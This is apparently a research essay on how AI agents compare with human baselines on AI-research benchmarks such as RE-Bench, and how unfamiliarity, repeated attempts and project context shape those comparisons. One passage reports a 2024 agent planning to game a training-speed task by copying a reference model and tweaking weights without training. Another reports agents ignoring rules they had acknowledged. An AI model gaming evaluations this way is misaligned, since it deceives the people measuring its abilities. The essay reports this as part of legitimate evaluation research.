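The easiest step is to record when each person first gets a valid result. In the map-programming study, the experimenters used video to time when each participant's program first ran and displayed the map, and took that as the completion time. METR already has screen recordings of its HCAST baselines and could do something similar without hiring anyone. On RE-Bench tasks, the score is typically visible during the attempt, according to joelbkr, so a log of scores would be enough.

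"Valid" needs a careful definition, because if the task is to speed up a training script, someone could submit the original script as a valid answer in the first minute. The time to the first score better than the starting one would be more informative, though it includes some productive work as well as ramp-up. This measure would be most useful alongside one of the other designs. If prepared people reach their first improvement two hours sooner but finish with the same score as unprepared people, they didn't need the time that preparation saved.

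## Do agents gain an unfair advantage when time is short?

In 2024, agents beat people on RE-Bench when both had two hours, but people did better with eight hours or more. Neev Parikh, of METR's technical staff, said in a podcast interview that December (The Cognitive Revolution, *Can AIs do AI R&D?*) that people made little progress in the first two hours because they were spending time understanding the problem and reading about common approaches. An agent might write a solution in three minutes and have a better score within 15 minutes. Later, agents often got stuck repeating their first idea, while people, who now understood the code, made bigger improvements.

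At eight hours, the agents ranked between roughly the 10th and 40th percentiles of the human scores. Even the best score from 64 hours of agent attempts was slightly below the average human score at eight hours.

METR only ran eight-hour human attempts, so a two-hour human score measures the progress of someone who still has six hours left. Spending those first two hours reading can be sensible in an eight-hour attempt, but it would be a bad plan if two hours were all the person had. An agent's two-hour score, on the other hand, could be the best of four separate half-hour runs.

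Human scores beyond eight hours also come from several people. For a 32-hour budget, METR repeatedly drew four people's eight-hour attempts at random and averaged the best score from each draw. If ramp-up takes two hours, the four people together spend eight of the 32 hours on it, while one person working for 32 hours would spend only two.

### What could explain the early lead?

At least six things could produce this pattern, and each predicts something different about how scores change with time:

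| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| People need ramp-up time | Human scores stay low and then climb. Preparation moves the whole human curve earlier |
| People pace themselves for eight hours | People who know they have only two hours score better at two hours |
| Agents write and test code faster | Agents lead in the first minutes even against people who know the code. Slow experiments shrink the lead |
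| Agents have memorised more background knowledge | Agents lead by more on standard problems than on strange ones |
| Agents get several attempts | The lead shrinks if each side gets one attempt, or if nobody can see the scores |
| Agents stop improving early | Agents' scores flatten, so people catch up even if they are slow |

Several of these explanations are probably true at once. To see how much ramp-up could explain, suppose an agent's score levels off and people reach the same score after $t^*$ hours. If the only effect of ramp-up is to delay people by $F$ hours, people who already knew the code would reach that score after $t^* - F$ hours.

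On RE-Bench, people caught up with agents somewhere between two and eight hours. If ramp-up took two hours and people caught up after three, those who already knew the code would have needed only one hour, so ramp-up would account for two-thirds of the time that agents were ahead. If people caught up after seven hours, the same ramp-up would account for less than a third.

PaperBench has a similar but much later crossover. Starace and colleagues ran o1 for 36 hours and found that its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, yet people took more than 24 hours to overtake it. These people wrote all their code from scratch, so they had no codebase to learn. Even if reading the paper took five hours, people who already knew it would have needed about 19 hours to catch up. Agents can therefore hold a long early lead even when people don't have to learn an unfamiliar codebase.

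There is also little direct evidence of what people did in their first two hours on RE-Bench. METR has their scores and some notes on their ideas, which make Parikh's account plausible. But METR recorded participants' screens only on HCAST, not on RE-Bench, so nobody can check the account against a recording.

#### Speed and background knowledge

Speed must explain part of the agents' lead. Someone who knew the code well would still struggle to write and test a real improvement in 15 minutes. According to *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol takes an average of three minutes on each SWE-bench Verified task. Speed matters less when the experiments are slow. If a training run takes an hour and there is only one machine, neither humans nor agents can complete more than eight runs in a working day.

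Background knowledge is harder to separate from speed. People looked things up during the first hour or two, while agents rarely used the internet even when they could. METR may also have tried giving the agents relevant papers, but Parikh recalled that this didn't help much. Either the agents already knew what they needed, or they were bad at noticing what they didn't know. Kwa and colleagues found signs of the second problem in their other tasks. In one, agents guessed how an interface worked and read the local documentation only after getting an error.

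METR designed RE-Bench so that a memorised solution wouldn't be enough. One task is to build a language model without using division or exponentiation, which rules out many standard methods. Yet on the task of writing a fast GPU routine, OpenAI's o1-preview beat every human participant. Writing such routines is a specialised skill that many machine learning researchers rarely use, so the result is consistent with broad knowledge helping agents, though it is only one task.

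*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) comes closer to removing the benefit of background knowledge, because both people and agents play games whose rules they have to discover. The best of the participating college students scored higher than the agents, including those that used Claude Opus 5. After a worse round, people set a new personal best in the next 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents were more likely to repeat a strategy that worked fairly well. They did better in games that needed long sequences of actions or exact calculation.

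This suggests that agents don't automatically win when both sides start from nothing. But comparing an agent with the best of several students favors people, and a game is quite different from a research codebase.

### How much do repeated attempts help?

The 2024 agents scored much better with sixteen half-hour runs, keeping the best one, than with one eight-hour run. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour runs and o1-preview with two-hour runs, although METR ran the two models with different agent software.

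A simple model shows why this works even if no run learns from the others. Suppose most runs score poorly and a few score well, following an exponential distribution with mean $m$. The expected best score from $k$ independent runs is

$$m\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

That gives $m$ for one run, about $2.1m$ for four, $3.4m$ for 16 and $4.7m$ for 64. Each fourfold increase in runs adds a similar amount, so the scores form a nearly straight line when time is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

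Real scores have a limit, so the line must eventually flatten. joelbkr recalls that it never quite did as METR's staff collected more data, although they had expected it to flatten soon because the agents made such silly mistakes. Scores within a single long attempt usually do level off.

Parikh explained in the interview that the method only works if the agent can see its score, so it can tell which attempt was best, and can reset everything between attempts. Most RE-Bench tasks allow both, but a lot of research doesn't. A researcher choosing between two explanations of a strange result has no score, and a large training run may be too expensive to repeat.

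An eight-hour agent run cost an average of $123 in model fees, while a person received $855, so an evaluator could buy nearly seven runs for the price of one human attempt. Giving agents repeated attempts may therefore be less unfair than it seems, even though people get only one. However, model fees leave out time on the graphics processors, and seven runs need seven times as much of it as one run.

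### Do agents still stop improving early?

Scores can level off because an agent is stuck or because it has stopped working. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs from their task suite by cause. An early GPT-4 agent repeated the same failed action in 12 of 31 runs, but o1 did so in only 2 of 32. In half of its failed runs, o1 abandoned the task or submitted an answer without checking it.

Newer agents also stop early. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a base language model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average, according to joelbkr. Longer runs tended to score higher. A flat score after the third hour may therefore be a poor measure of what the agent could have done with the rest of the time.

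Evidence on whether extra time helps is mixed:

- In *ReX-MLE* (2025), agents worked on medical imaging challenges. Extending the limit from 24 to 72 hours barely helped most of them, and their average ranks were still between the 6th and 33rd percentiles.
- In *AutoDataBench* (2026), Kimi K3 wrote tasks whose difficulty had to suit another model. Its score rose from 0.184 with 45 minutes to 0.541 with three hours.
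- In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents worked on open research problems based on 15 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol had the shortest median run, at 2.9 hours, and the best results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the longest, at 19.5 hours, and some of the worst.

The last comparison mostly shows that some agents are both slower and weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol might still gain from another ten hours. Only the first two comparisons changed the time limit, and their results differ, perhaps because the agents could learn more from extra time in one than in the other. Kimi K3 couldn't work out how hard its tasks were by reasoning alone, so it needed time to run the other model on them and adjust. The medical imaging agents seem to have lacked good methods, and more hours with the same methods didn't help.

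Equal time budgets are also becoming less common. SWE-Marathon, a set of large software projects that *BixBench3* describes, gives agents 2 to 10 hours for work that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Agents that succeed finish in a small fraction of the human time, so there is little reason to ask whether agents or humans lead after two hours.

### Where do agents stand on RE-Bench now?

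The best agent in METR's public run logs now nearly always matches the average person at eight hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles these logs, which record whether each attempt reached the pass mark set by people who worked for seven to nine hours:

| Model | Attempts that reached the pass mark |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| o1 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
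| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Time spent learning the code is a much weaker explanation for Opus 4.6's result than for the agents' lead in two-hour attempts in 2024, because it takes up a much smaller share of an eight-hour attempt. Even if people lost two hours to it, they still had six for productive work. People who already knew the code would then have had a third more productive time, which would probably raise the pass mark only somewhat.

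The logs record only passes and failures, so they don't show whether Opus 4.6 would pass that higher mark. They also can't show how it compares with the best people. METR recruited participants through professional contacts, graduate programmes, its own hiring process and the freelancing site Upwork. Upwork participants tended to do slightly worse than the professional contacts, so the average includes some people who were well below the top of the field.

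The exact percentages also need some caution. Opus 4.6's 97% covers only seven tasks and is consistent with 38 passes in 39 attempts. Cheating could also inflate a pass rate. In 2024, one agent asked to speed up a training script planned to copy the finished reference model and slightly change a few weights, without training anything. Kwa and colleagues judged that cheating didn't meaningfully affect their 2025 results, but that was before Opus 4.6.

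Google's RE-Bench results can be compared with the work of people who knew the tasks well. Scores are scaled so that the starting solution gets 0 and a reference solution by the task's designer gets 1. According to Parikh, designers usually knew the field well and spent a few days to a week on their solutions. They had also built the environment, so they did not have to learn it.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average score of 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, the newer model cut the running time of a fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, while the task designer's version took 94. Because the models are compared with the designers' solutions, the time newcomers need to learn a codebase can't explain these scores.

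Repeated attempts may explain some of the agents' advantage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes giving the agent 16 attempts of two hours each, which Google counts as a 32-hour budget. Google kept the best score, except on one task where the agent couldn't see its scores, and left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. In METR's logs, Gemini 3 Pro reached the human average in 35% of single attempts. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an agent can produce an excellent result in 16 attempts even if it is unreliable in any one of them.

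The Stanford compilation doesn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.6 almost always reaches the pass mark used for RE-Bench, so results based on that mark could hardly measure improvement over it. On TasteVal, where experts had paid reading time and didn't have to write code, Opus 5.5 still did better than the best expert attempts. Current agents therefore don't need the code to be unfamiliar to outperform experts.

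### Is the comparison unfair?

The two-hour result from 2024 is a poor guide to what researchers can do in two hours on their own projects, where they wouldn't need to spend most of that time familiarizing themselves with the work. METR's participants also weren't aiming for their best result by the two-hour mark, so the score may even underestimate what newcomers can do in that time.

Learning an unfamiliar codebase takes a person hours and an agent minutes. A common reply is that agents haven't seen the project's code either and get no extra time to read it. This is a good answer to the charge that agents had inside knowledge, but it doesn't make the human score a better estimate of an insider's ability, because the person still spends those hours learning the code.

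Fast reading is nevertheless a real ability. If an agent can find its way around a new codebase in ten minutes, its users benefit every time they give it a new one. The same is true of broad knowledge of libraries and methods. Subtracting these advantages to make the comparison more even would hide useful information about agents. In a long project, though, people learn the code once and keep the benefit, so the agent's quick start matters less with each further task.

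Knowledge of the test itself would be an unfair advantage even over an expert contractor, and it wouldn't carry over to new work. Later models may have gained this knowledge during training, because METR published transcripts of the agents' RE-Bench attempts in 2024. The pass rates can't show how much of the improvement since then, if any, comes from this.

For contract work, newcomers are the right comparison. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique of METR's task suite, likens RE-Bench to "an actual contract job" for a machine learning researcher. A client who hires a contractor pays for the hours spent learning the code, so leaving those hours out would understate what the contractor costs. But most clients want the finished job, so the eight-hour result is more relevant to them than the two-hour one. Another commenter points out that most tasks longer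 than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained, so the comparison with a contractor fits less well as the work gets longer.

Different claims therefore need different human baselines:

| Claim | Suitable comparison | What RE-Bench supports |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can do a self-contained job as well as an outside expert can in a day | Newcomers with eight hours | Yes, for Opus 4.6 and the average participant on these seven tasks |
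| An agent can do more than an outside expert in two hours | Newcomers who know they have two hours | Probably, but METR's participants were working towards eight |
| An agent can match a researcher on that person's own project | People who know the project | Very little, whatever the time budget |
| An agent is too weak to automate research | Newcomers, if the agent loses to them | Some support when scores are low, but a high score doesn't prove the opposite |

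The last claim matters most for safety evaluations. An agent that loses to newcomers would presumably lose by more to people who know the project, so a low score is more reassuring when the human baseline comes from newcomers. Google also treats low scores on RE-Bench as reassuring. It argues that the tasks cover only a narrow part of researchers' work, so a model that scores poorly on them is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 1.27 was still below Google's alert level.

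This reasoning stops working once agents do well. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic ran into this problem with Opus 4.6, which had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic still concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that the model couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The employees could judge the model on work inside projects they knew, which RE-Bench can't test, but 16 opinions from the company that makes the model are weak evidence for such an important conclusion.

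## How do agents compare with researchers who already know the project?

RE-Bench doesn't compare agents with researchers who already know the project, because the people who set its pass marks were new to the code. A few studies from 2026 come closer by letting people who know the work set the standard. In the most detailed one, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two machine learning papers that were not yet public, then asked the papers' authors to review the results like conference submissions. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not have memorised the papers' findings or found them online.

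One paper, which Kirgis and colleagues call Personas, studies whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other, TabPFN, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly.

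Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, further GPU credit, and web access. The Personas authors gave their agent's paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject"), and the TabPFN authors gave theirs 1 ("Strong Reject"). Both groups had spent months on these questions and used far more computing time, so the scores measure six days of an agent's work against the standard of a finished project.

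### Did the agents lack context or judgement?

The agents received the research question and some written background, about as much as a new collaborator might learn in a first meeting. The TabPFN background was quite detailed. It named existing detection methods, explained why many of them raise false alarms, and listed four properties of the models that a good detector might use. The Personas background explained why personas matter for safety, what is wrong with current ways of controlling them, and which three results the agent should produce. Neither background contained code, experimental results, or a list of ideas that the authors had already rejected.

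Some of their failures do look like missing context. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the TabPFN attempt, already knew from experience that the internal signals the agent tested don't work. The agent needed up to 14 hours to rule out its six approaches, and a colleague on the project might have saved it much of that time. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute remarked that the other agent had missed the point of the Personas paper, which was partly to create a space of traits for training future personas. The background didn't mention that aim. (Africa added that this comment wouldn't belong in a formal review.)

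Most of the problems in the reviews and run logs have little to do with project knowledge, though:

| Failure | Would knowing the project have helped? |
|---|---|
| Testing internal signals that Nguyen knew don't work | Yes |
| Missing what the Personas authors wanted the traits for | Yes |
| Choosing five traits by hand and using small, home-made datasets | Partly. Africa suggested a standard list of personality traits, which anyone can look up |
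| Concluding that no internal signal can work after testing a few | No |
| Ending exploration after 5 of the 42 planned hours | No |
| Leaving about 60% of the model budget unspent | No |
| Exceeding the page limit | No, it was in the instructions |

AI reviewers who saw only the finished paper also found many of the same problems. One pointed out that negative results from six hand-designed statistics don't prove that no better one exists, which was Nguyen's main criticism. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying something new. Missing context is a poor explanation for the agents' failure to fix problems that reviewers with no inside knowledge could see.

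The agents also left a lot of public information unused. Their papers cited 16 and 36 references, compared with 52 and 69 in the authors' own papers. Kirgis and colleagues list "context awareness" among the five causes of failure, but they use the term for agents losing track of their budgets and deadlines, not for lacking knowledge of the project.

The agents also had trouble keeping context. A software bug forced the agent's session to restart 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and each restart erased some of what the agent had learned. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the two papers were about equally poor. But the agents also forgot instructions as the software compressed older parts of their logs, whereas a person who learns a project's rules usually still knows them days later. Early in the run, the agents acknowledged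 rules about how long to explore, and later ignored them.

Getting the machines to work, which can take people many hours, did not hold the agents back. They debugged rented graphics processors, ran hundreds of experiments and resolved every technical problem except the bug that caused the restarts. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

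A repeat of the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, had similar problems. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. It did find a real dataset with the right kind of change, which the first agent had used only for some final checks.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in this kind of research.

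The main gap in the evidence on familiarity is that no human outsider tried the same task. An expert from another laboratory, given the same background and six days, might also have scored 2 out of 6. METR's January note lists missing context and poorly defined goals as separate ways in which real work differs from its own tasks. The two research questions differ from RE-Bench in both ways, so the low scores can't be attributed to either one alone. Testing a group of human outsiders would help separate these effects, as would giving a second set of agents the authors' notes on what they had already tried.

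### Can agents meet an employer's standard?

Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's regular work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of tests that judged models by the standards Epoch applies to people. The round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme.

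In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre. An agent can therefore be good enough to replace a contractor on a task and still fall short of the people who normally do it.

Some of the difference between those two standards probably comes from context. An employee knows what Epoch has already published, what its readers care about and which mistakes colleagues will object to. But an employer may also expect better work from its permanent staff, so the difference can't be used to measure familiarity.

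Hong and colleagues point out that the tasks required the models to gather context for themselves. A low mark may mean that a model never found the relevant material, or that it found the material but still did poor work. They report that on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Knowing the organisation could help with that last problem, since what counts as a key finding depends partly on what readers already know. It is less likely to stop models from relying on their first attempts, which the agents in the shadow evaluations also did.

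### What does a new contributor inherit?

Researchers on an established project build on earlier work, and the NanoGPT speedrun shows what they pass on. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, with each new record building on the code of the previous one.

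For a July study, METR (2026) interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. One spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process. That contributor's latest record took about 10 minutes, though they called this unrepresentative. If learning took 50 of the first 70 hours, it averages less than three hours per record across their 18 records.

Familiarity saved the two contributors the time needed to learn the project, but neither felt that experience made it quicker to find improvements. Their tools and intuition got better while the remaining ideas became harder to find.

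A newcomer to the speedrun, human or agent, inherits working code and a public list of what succeeded. Much of what contributors know beyond that is not written down. The contributor with 18 records estimated that they spent another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Both contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which someone who has only the code may try again.

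Agents can also start with too much knowledge of a project. When METR started them from a record set in 2024, it found signs that they already knew about later improvements from their training. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 set out to "apply known speedrun improvements". METR instead used a March 2026 record for its main results, and none of the models it tested showed knowledge of later improvements. METR (2026) also counted four recent records credited to AI agents by April, so people now inherit work from agents too.

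### Albanie's case for giving agents the project's history

If insiders owe their speed to things they have read and heard, agents might gain the same advantage by reading them too. The machine learning researcher Samuel Albanie made this argument in a comment on Kwa and colleagues' paper:

1. People benefit greatly from onboarding on tasks that depend on context. Albanie takes tenfold as a rough summary of the difference between METR's contractors and maintainers, and attributes most of it to onboarding costs that the maintainers had already paid and could spread over many tasks.
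2. AI models read much faster than people, but nobody gives them what a new colleague would see. Albanie lists chat threads, emails, plans, priorities, transcripts of conversations, records of past commands, code changes and other issues. He calls this unused information a "context overhang".
3. Once agents have it, they will gain at least most of the benefit that people get from onboarding. They might gain more, because an agent could read 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads.
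4. Many long and valuable tasks depend heavily on context.
5. METR's trend comes from tasks that need little context, so it will turn out too cautious as evaluators move on to longer, more representative tasks.

Albanie therefore predicted a sharp rise in time horizons, followed by smoother growth. He attributes the delay to organisations storing this information in forms meant for people, and to the security risk of giving an agent access to all of it.

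The factor of ten comes from METR's four timed tasks, and Albanie accepts that selection may explain part of it. A fixed delay of about 80 minutes for newcomers would fit those tasks at least as well. In that case, an insider would finish a newcomer's eight-hour task in 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is only 1.2 times as fast.

The size of the predicted rise also depends on whose time sets the scale. Suppose newcomers always take ten times as long as insiders, and an agent without the project's history has an 80-minute horizon measured in newcomers' time. If the history helps the agent as much as it helps people, its horizon changes like this:

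| | In newcomers' time | In insiders' time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the project's history | 80 min | 8 min |
| Agent with the project's history | 800 min | 80 min |

If an evaluator gives the agent the history but keeps using newcomers' times, the measured horizon will jump tenfold, equivalent to about 14 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. If the evaluator switches to insiders' times in the same step, the horizon will stay at 80 minutes. It would jump on that measure only if agents gained more from the history than people do.

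A prediction market on METR's next doubling time later resolved to yes because of o3's results. These results don't support Albanie's explanation. METR had tested o3 on its usual self-contained tasks, so the faster growth in horizons didn't come from access to emails and chat threads.

### Do notes from earlier work help agents?

The best measurements come from *SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Zhu and colleagues started with 1,100 software tasks from the SWE-bench family and found 376 related ones by following references between issues and pull requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first attempted the original tasks, and they saved a full log of each attempt and its short final summary. Agents then worked on the related tasks with or without this material.

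On a subset of 99 related tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared five ways of supplying it to Sonnet 4.5:

| What the agent had | Tasks solved out of 99 |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 26 |
| All the logs, to use as it chose | 26 |
| The most relevant log | 27 |
| All the summaries, to use as it chose | 22 |
| The most relevant summary | 34 |

The relevant summary seems to have helped, while the relevant log made almost no difference. The logs averaged about 25,600 tokens and the summaries 217. The agent could read the whole log but got little from it, so reading speed is not enough. The gain from the summary was only eight tasks, so some of it may be chance.

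When the agent had to choose for itself, it picked the right summary for 36% of the tasks and the right log for 18%. Knowing which information is relevant may also explain some of the difference between newcomers and insiders. In the earlier example of a model whose error jumps after a restart, the project member remembers that a colleague rewrote the data loading last month. An agent given every message the team has ever sent would have that fact, but it would still have to recognise that it matters.

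Better search tools can do some of this work. Supermemory, a program that stores and retrieves past work for agents, raised the number of tasks solved to about 30, and another program, OpenViking, did nearly as well. They cut the average time per task from 6.4 minutes to 5.0 and 4.2 minutes, respectively. With a third program, Mem0, the agent did slightly worse than with no earlier work.

Zhu and colleagues also gave five agents the right summary on all 376 related tasks. The results make a rough comparison with Albanie's tenfold benefit possible. With $\beta$ set to 1 in METR's formula and the tasks unchanged, the horizon grows by the same factor as the odds of success:

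| Model | Solved without summary | Solved with the right summary | Implied growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7% | 23.4% | 1.25 times |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.6% | 23.9% | 1.08 times |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 16.2% | 21.5% | 1.42 times |
| GLM-5 | 18.4% | 19.4% | 1.07 times |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 19.7% | 22.1% | 1.16 times |

All five agents improved, so the benefit is less likely to be pure chance, but even the largest gain is far below tenfold. Four of the five also finished sooner, by an average of 1 to 4.5 minutes. METR's contractors lost more than an hour per task to unfamiliarity and other differences, whereas these agents took only 6 to 13 minutes per task without any help. An agent has much less time to save, so any large benefit from context would have to come from solving more tasks.

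The test was generous in one way, because for at least 113 of the 376 tasks, the pull request that fixed the earlier issue also fixed the new one, so the summary could describe almost the same repair. In other ways it was much weaker than what Albanie had in mind. The summaries came from another agent's attempts, which Zhu and colleagues didn't filter for quality, and they contained nothing about a team's plans, priorities or conversations. The researchers also deleted each repository's version history before the agent started. This was sensible, since the history might have given away the solution, but it removed one of the main places where a newcomer can learn why the code looks the way it does.

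Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may be better at finding and using the right information.

### Can agents learn from their own experience?

People gain much of their context by doing the work, and until recently agents seemed unable to do the same. Epoch AI tests this with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play the opening of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game with 21 possible objectives. They can take notes between games, and only the last games count. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games.

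Advice from an experienced player helped the models more than practice did. With a strategy guide, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, and a more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions later had a larger effect. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that agents did better with the right advice from someone else than with records of their own experience.

The July result was out of date by October, because newer models could learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's score after ten games with its score when it has only two and must do its best straight away. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with the extra practice, and other leading models completed two or three more.

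According to Epoch AI's October update, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had used the same card, so discovering it was legitimate learning. Epoch has since banned the card because it wanted to test more than whether a model could find a single trick.

Agents that remember more don't always score better. Agent software summarizes older material once the record of the work reaches a certain length. Raising that limit from 250,000 tokens to about 90% of the model's maximum improved Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.5's by 13.3. An outside audit of the July version also found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch decided not to make agents tidy their notes because it considers keeping good notes part of the skill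 being tested.

EBR-bench has an unusual human baseline because Epoch paid participants to learn the game. It recruited 15 people, 13 of whom stayed, and paid each for up to 60 hours. They could play ten games, and only the last two counted. An experienced player needs two to four hours per game, so the practice games alone could take a working week. Since GPT-6 Astra came out, the best models have outperformed the median participant on average and occasionally matched the top one. Unfamiliarity explains this result less well than it explains RE-Bench's two-hour scores, because participants had time to learn the game.

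Newer models may also need less experience. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a player learns unfamiliar interactive environments. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed.

Games, however, give quick and clear feedback, while a researcher may wait weeks to find out that an idea was poor. The TabPFN agent did get regular feedback from AI reviewers, but it didn't change its approach after ten rounds of "Weak Reject". That agent ran on Opus 4.8, one of the models that failed to improve at the board game in July. Opus 5.5, which does improve, might handle the research task better.

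Albanie's prediction needs a more direct test than any of these. Researchers could run the same agent on open tasks from a real project, giving it the code alone, the code plus the team's full archive, or the code plus one page of notes that a maintainer considers relevant. Maintainers and newcomers would do similar tasks for comparison. Because the tasks would be unsolved, as METR's internal issues were, the archive could not contain the finished answers, and the project's history would not have to be deleted. If the page of notes helped but the archive didn't, the agent's problem would be finding the right information. If neither helped on open-ended research questions like those of Kirgis and colleagues, missing context would probably not explain the agents' failures there.
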